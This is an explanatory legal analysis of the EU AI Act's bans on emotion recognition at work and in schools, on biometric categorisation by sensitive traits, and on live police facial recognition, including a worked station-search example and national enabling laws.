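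The distinction is less clear for states that are partly physical and partly emotional. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods, and how a system could reliably tell signs of pain from signs of emotion. Stress is probably the most important case for employers, since many wearable devices are marketed as measuring it. The Commission treats general stress monitoring at work as prohibited, although one could argue that a fast heartbeat is a physical state.

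It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions, because Article 3(39) mentions them and point (f) doesn't. Software might, for example, infer from employees' faces in video calls that they intend to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read intentions into the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this unsettled, partly because it finds no mention of intentions in recital 44. The recital does mention them when it describes the risks, but not when it calls for the ban. According to Kolman, Feiler and König think the examples in recital 18 probably concern only emotions, so the Act offers little help with what an intention is.

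### Workplaces, schools and the two exceptions

The European Commission applies the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace to job applicants because employers already have power over them, even though applicants aren't yet in a workplace in the ordinary sense. Kindt and Jasserand agree. Recruiters therefore can't use AI to judge candidates' emotions in a video interview. The ban also protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and people who work outside an office. In education, it covers public and private institutions at all levels, online teaching and admissions. A language-learning app may detect its users' emotions if they use it privately, but a school can't require students to use that function.

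Some systems infer emotions only as a side function. Exam software may track students' eyes to catch cheating, but the Commission considers it banned if it also detects anxiety. Cameras that look for aggressive behaviour in a football stadium inevitably film the security staff too. The Commission leaves such systems outside the ban if their main aim isn't to assess employees, and expects safeguards against screening them. It is less certain whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions. The Commission suggests in a footnote that this capability can be enough for the ban to apply when a provider sells a system. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the system's purpose.

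The medical and safety exceptions are both narrow. Recital 44's only example of a medical reason is therapeutic use, which requires a medical device with a CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU requirements. An employee with autism may use emotion recognition as an aid, but an employer can't use it to look for burnout or depression among staff. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer may measure the anxiety of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if this is strictly necessary and no less intrusive method would work, but can't then use the data to assess that person's performance. Member states may protect workers further and forbid even medical uses.

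The Commission also allows emotion recognition for personal training, for example of call centre staff, if the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the person's job. This is sensible, but it has no clear basis in the Act, which lists only medical and safety reasons. A company that relies on this exception therefore has little legal support beyond the Commission's Guidelines.

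### Criticism of the emotion recognition ban

Many critics wanted a much broader ban on emotion recognition. If the science is as weak as recital 44 suggests, it is also weak when police and shops use it. Kolman recounts that the EU's data protection authorities and Austria, among others, called for banning the technology almost everywhere. Parliament wanted the ban to cover law enforcement and border management. More accurate systems wouldn't remove the objection, because they would intrude even further into people's feelings.

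The reply is that emotion recognition systems outside the ban are high-risk, so strict duties apply, and deployers must tell people when they are exposed to one. Other laws also limit emotion recognition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank's analysis of employees' and customers' emotions breached the GDPR, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

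This reply is only partly convincing. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for such systems until December 2027, and systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Unless a system profiles people, its provider may also decide that it poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. Systems that infer emotions from text aren't emotion recognition systems under the Act, so they are high-risk only if someone uses them for another listed purpose, such as deciding on promotions.

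### Sorting people by biometric data

Point (g) prohibits biometric categorisation systems that sort people individually, based on their biometric data, to deduce or infer any of these traits:

- race;
- religion or philosophical convictions;
- political opinions;
- membership of a trade union;
- sexual orientation or sex life.

The list of traits is exhaustive and doesn't include age, sex, disability or health, so a billboard that estimates viewers' ages to choose an advertisement is outside the ban. Categorisation by other sensitive traits that data protection law protects, such as health, is high-risk.

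Article 3(40) defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The definition excludes a function that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. This exclusion can cover an online shop's filter that analyses a customer's face to show how a product would look on them. According to the European Commission, it does not cover a system that infers social media users' political views from their photographs in order to send them political messages. Such a system may be ancillary to advertising, but it is not technically necessary.

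Point (g) covers systems that are supposed to infer people's religion from their faces, but not those that infer it from a headscarf or a cross, because clothes and accessories aren't biometric data. The Commission also applies the ban to inferences from tattoos, without explaining why it treats tattoos like faces rather than like jewellery. A system that sorts people by skin colour is allowed, but one that is supposed to recognise race from a voice is banned. Providers could try to exploit this by labelling their categories as skin tones and leaving customers to draw conclusions about race. An authority would then have to show that the system's real objective was to infer race.

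The ban on biometric categorisation doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. Developers sometimes need to know whether a training set contains enough faces from each ethnic group, because a model trained on unbalanced data may discriminate. Doctors may sort images by skin colour to diagnose cancer. Police officers may filter suspected child abuse images by features such as eye colour, scars or hand shape to identify victims and suspects.

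Besides labelling and filtering, point (g) exempts "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", but the scope of this exemption is less clear. Read alone, the phrase could allow the police to infer people's religion or sexual orientation from their faces, even with unlawfully obtained images. This would exempt some of the most dangerous uses of a technology that lawmakers had decided to ban. The Commission applies the condition of lawful acquisition to categorisation too. Recital 30 supports this narrower reading, and its example of sorting images by hair or eye colour suggests that lawmakers had much less harmful uses in mind.

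## Live facial recognition by the police

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims. In a typical system, cameras film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with those of people the police are looking for. Even for a permitted aim, the police must follow the procedure in paragraphs 2 to 7, and none of the other original bans has such a procedure.

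### What the ban covers

The ban covers identification but not verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be. A passport gate, for example, verifies a traveller by comparing their face with the photograph in the passport. Facial recognition is the usual example of a system covered by the ban, but systems that recognise people at a distance by their gait or voice can also be covered.

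Identification still counts as real-time after a short delay, so that the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Act doesn't define a significant delay in minutes. The Commission's Guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. Many people cross a railway station in five minutes, so under that test the police could argue that a search run 15 minutes later is no longer live. A court might well reject this as the kind of circumvention the definition is meant to prevent.

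A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, whoever owns it and even if they need a ticket. Stations, shops and stadiums qualify. Websites, prisons and border control areas don't, and neither do offices or factories that only staff and invited visitors may enter. *Prohibited practices*, an overview from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police cameras in a shopping mall. Some places are harder to classify. Members of the European Parliament (2024) asked the Commission about cameras outside a school that film both the public area and people entering the premises. The pavement is clearly publicly accessible, even if the school isn't, so a live police system that identifies passers-by there should fall under the ban.

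Law enforcement means preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, or carrying out sentences. It includes work that others do on behalf of the police, such as a railway company running the system at their request, but not a supermarket looking for known shoplifters on its own initiative. Article 5, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, leaves the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data in force for such private uses, which makes the supermarket's system hard to justify.

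Point (h) bans only use, so a company may sell a live facial recognition system even to a police force that has no right to use it, and the police may install it. A ban on sales would have been hard to combine with the exceptions, since the police can't use a system that nobody may supply. Article 5 therefore puts the responsibility on the police and anyone acting for them. The manufacturer has only the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, most of which don't apply until December 2027.

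The Bundesnetzagentur explains that, unlike most of Article 5, the ban rests on the EU's power to legislate on data protection rather than its power over the internal market. Because Ireland and Denmark have special arrangements on EU police and justice cooperation, this legal basis means that point (h) largely doesn't bind their police (recitals 40 and 41).

### The three permitted aims

The police may use live identification only if it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

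1. a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
3. locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in that member state is at least four years.

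The Act words some of the exceptions more loosely than others. "Targeted" and "specific" describe the search for victims but not the search for missing persons, and the Act doesn't define who is missing. An adult who has left home and doesn't want to be found might count, though it would be difficult to show that using facial recognition to find them is strictly necessary. A threat to someone's life must be imminent, while a terrorist attack need only be foreseeable. The police could stretch "foreseeable" to cover almost any large public event, but the threat must also be genuine, which should require evidence of a particular danger.

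Under the third aim, the police can use live identification only for offences that are listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law. The annex lists sixteen kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, environmental crime and organised or armed robbery. Ordinary theft and fraud are not on the list, so the police can't use live identification to catch a pickpocket or a swindler, however long the possible sentence. *Prohibited AI Practices* describes the annex as a list of serious crimes with at least four years' imprisonment, but the annex doesn't mention sentences. Because the four-year threshold applies to the longest sentence the law allows, not the one a suspect is likely to get, some fairly minor drug dealing could qualify.

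Whatever the aim, paragraph 2 lets the police use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. They must know whom they are looking for, at least from a photograph, so they can't use it to find out who attended a demonstration.

### Searching a railway station for an abducted child

Suppose a man abducts an eight-year-old girl. An hour later, a witness sees them walking into a railway station. The girl's parents give the police a recent photograph of her. The station has two hundred cameras, and trains leave every few minutes.

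The police first need a national law that authorises live identification, because Article 5 doesn't itself give them the power to use it. Paragraph 5, reproduced on the website of the compliance firm Prighter, lets each member state authorise such use fully, partially or not at all. A state that authorises it must set rules on how the police request authorisation, who grants it and who supervises its use, and must specify the permitted aims and offences. It must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. If a girl disappears in a country that allows live identification only against terrorism, the police can't use it to look for her.

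The police should finish some of the work long before the abduction. They must have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what could go wrong and how humans will oversee it. They must also have registered the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they may start the search first and register later, but paragraph 2 has no such exception for the assessment. A police force that hasn't completed one can't lawfully start the search, even if the girl's life is in danger. The Digital Omnibus postponed the general duty to do these assessments, but Article 5 separately makes the assessment a condition of live use, so the safer reading is that the police need it now.

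Using the system must also be strictly necessary. The police have to consider how serious and likely the harm to the girl is if they don't use it, and how its use would affect everyone else in the station. They should also ask whether something less intrusive would work. The case for using the system is strong here because officers with a photograph can't watch every platform and the next train may take her out of reach. It would be much weaker if the only sighting were three days old and in another city.

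The search must also be limited in time, place and person. The police might ask for six hours, for the station and its entrances, and for a reference database that contains only the girl. If they have a picture of the man, they may want to add him too. He isn't a victim or a missing person, but they can include him under the third aim because kidnapping is in Annex II, provided that national law allows it and the sentence for kidnapping is long enough. They can't add forty burglars they have been trying to find for months just because the cameras are already running.

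The police then send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Recital 35, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 35*, calls for an "express and specific authorisation" for each use, so a general permit for the station would not be enough. The court or authority may approve the request only based on objective evidence or clear indications, such as the witness's statement, and must check that the use is necessary, proportionate and within all three limits.

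In urgent cases, the police may start using live facial recognition without prior authorisation, for example if they can't reach a judge before the next trains leave. The recital limits this exception to situations where it is effectively and objectively impossible to obtain authorisation first. The police must still request authorisation without undue delay, within 24 hours at the latest, and explain why they didn't ask earlier.

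If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. *Recital 35*, in the European Commission's official online copy, applies this to both what the system captured and what it produced, but not to material the police lawfully acquired under other laws. They may therefore keep the parents' photograph, and probably the station's ordinary security recordings. If they have already found the girl and arrested the man by then, Article 5 doesn't settle whether a court may use evidence they discovered as a result, which leaves the question mainly to national criminal procedure.

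Suppose the system reports a match on platform 9. No decision with an adverse legal effect on someone may rest solely on that output, because the match may well be false. If 60,000 people pass the cameras in six hours and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, it produces about six false alerts. Even if it also recognises the girl, only about one alert in seven is correct. An officer can go to the platform, compare the child with the photograph and talk to her. Arresting the man beside her just because of the alert would break the rule. It is less clear whether briefly asking him for identification has an "adverse legal effect", a term the Act doesn't define.

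Finally, the police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational data. These authorities send the Commission annual reports, which include the number of requests that courts and other authorities decided and the results. The Commission publishes its own annual reports with aggregated figures.

### Searches of recorded footage

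If the police save the station's recordings and search them for the girl's face the next day, point (h) doesn't apply. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) calls the distinction between live and later identification important, and its legal consequences are large. Later identification is high-risk but legal. Its main safeguards, in Article 26(10), are among the duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed.

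| | Live identification | Later search for a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Status under the Act | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as high-risk |
| Offences | Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises it | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decision courts can review |
| Latest time for the request | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours |
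| Exempt from authorisation | Nothing | First identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence |

The AI Act allows the police to use facial recognition to search recordings for a bicycle thief, but not to search live footage. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out that searching recordings still needs a basis in national law.

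The distinction makes sense if the main danger is that the police can follow and stop people as they move around a city, but less so if the danger is that people stop going to protests. Someone who fears being identified at a demonstration has little reason to care whether it happens that afternoon or the following week. One example is the Austrian case described in epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, in which police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and then investigated an innocent person. The digital rights group complained, and the data protection authority found that the police had acted unlawfully.

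### National laws so far

Italy has the clearest enabling law in force by late 2026. Legislative Decree 160/2026 took effect on 30 September and allows the police to use real-time biometric identification in specified cases with authorisation from the judicial authority, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The new power isn't evidence that the police have used the technology, although McConvey (2026) calls this a deployment in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*.

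The most disputed question was who authorises the use. According to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), written after the government's final approval but before the text was public, the police need a judge's authorisation for an investigation but only a public prosecutor's for prevention. The prosecutor can authorise live identification in a defined area for up to fifteen days and then renew the authorisation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition* reports that a parliamentary committee had proposed the broader term "magistrate".

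A prosecutor's authorisation may not be enough. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, and the Court of Justice has accepted prosecutors as a "judicial authority" for European arrest warrants if the government can't give them instructions in individual cases. But in *Prokuratuur* (2021), it held that a prosecutor who directs investigations and brings charges isn't independent enough to authorise access to phone data. Live identification of everyone in a station seems at least as intrusive as that. The Italian rule would be safer if a judge decided in both situations.

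In Germany, the Bundestag's interior committee approved a reform of the federal police law in July 2026 that would allow AI-based real-time surveillance, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. The bill still needed a final debate and vote, despite the headline. Austria's position on live use is unclear, and the ruling on the protest photograph doesn't clarify it because that case concerned a later search. Austrian police may not use live identification for any of the three aims unless an Austrian law allows it.

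More laws are likely. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights writes in *Data protection, privacy and new technologies* that police in a growing number of member states use or are considering remote biometric identification.

### Do the exceptions defeat the ban?

Critics argue that the exceptions permit the infrastructure that the ban was meant to prevent. To find one missing girl in a station, the police have to scan everyone there. They can't buy and connect two hundred cameras in the hour after she disappears, so the system must already be in place. Once it is, only legal rules prevent the police from using it more widely, and a later government can loosen national rules or ask the EU to change Article 5. The Verfassungsblog post argues that the Act failed to ban live identification effectively and still allows broad use, partly because "targeted" is vague. Rights groups also think the exceptions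 weaken protection against abuse, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*.

Defenders reply that the procedure keeps use rare. When Italy was preparing its decree, a Commission spokesperson warned that the ban has only strictly limited exceptions and that AI should not monitor people's daily movements (Eunews, 2026). Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office told Biometric Update that member states can't negotiate how they implement the Act, though they can adopt stricter rules. A state that distrusts the technology can decline to pass an enabling law, and its police then can't use the exceptions.

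This is a good answer to the claim that the Act lets the police scan crowds whenever they like, but not to the objection about infrastructure, because point (h) doesn't restrict installing cameras or buying software. Italy's draft decree also covered later searches, and would have let the police automatically process the biometric data of everyone at a venue. The Italian data protection authority objected in July that this didn't fit the Act's rules on targeted searches. According to noze, the final version has cameras record ordinary images, allows facial recognition only after a confirmed offence, and requires deletion after seven days unless an investigation is open.

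In *There are no concerns for democracy regarding AI-powered facial recognition* (Il Foglio, 2026), the legal scholar Filiberto Brozzetti argues that images alone aren't biometric data. This is correct under the Act, whose definition requires technical processing. But the same images become biometric data as soon as someone runs facial recognition software on them, so the protection depends on who can run it and on what evidence.

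The safeguards also depend on how strictly judges and prosecutors apply them. If a prosecutor keeps renewing a fifteen-day authorisation for the same station, each decision may look limited even though travellers are under surveillance all year. The Commission's annual reports could reveal some of this, since national authorities have to tell it how many requests were approved. A country that approves every request would warrant scrutiny, although its police might be asking only in strong cases.
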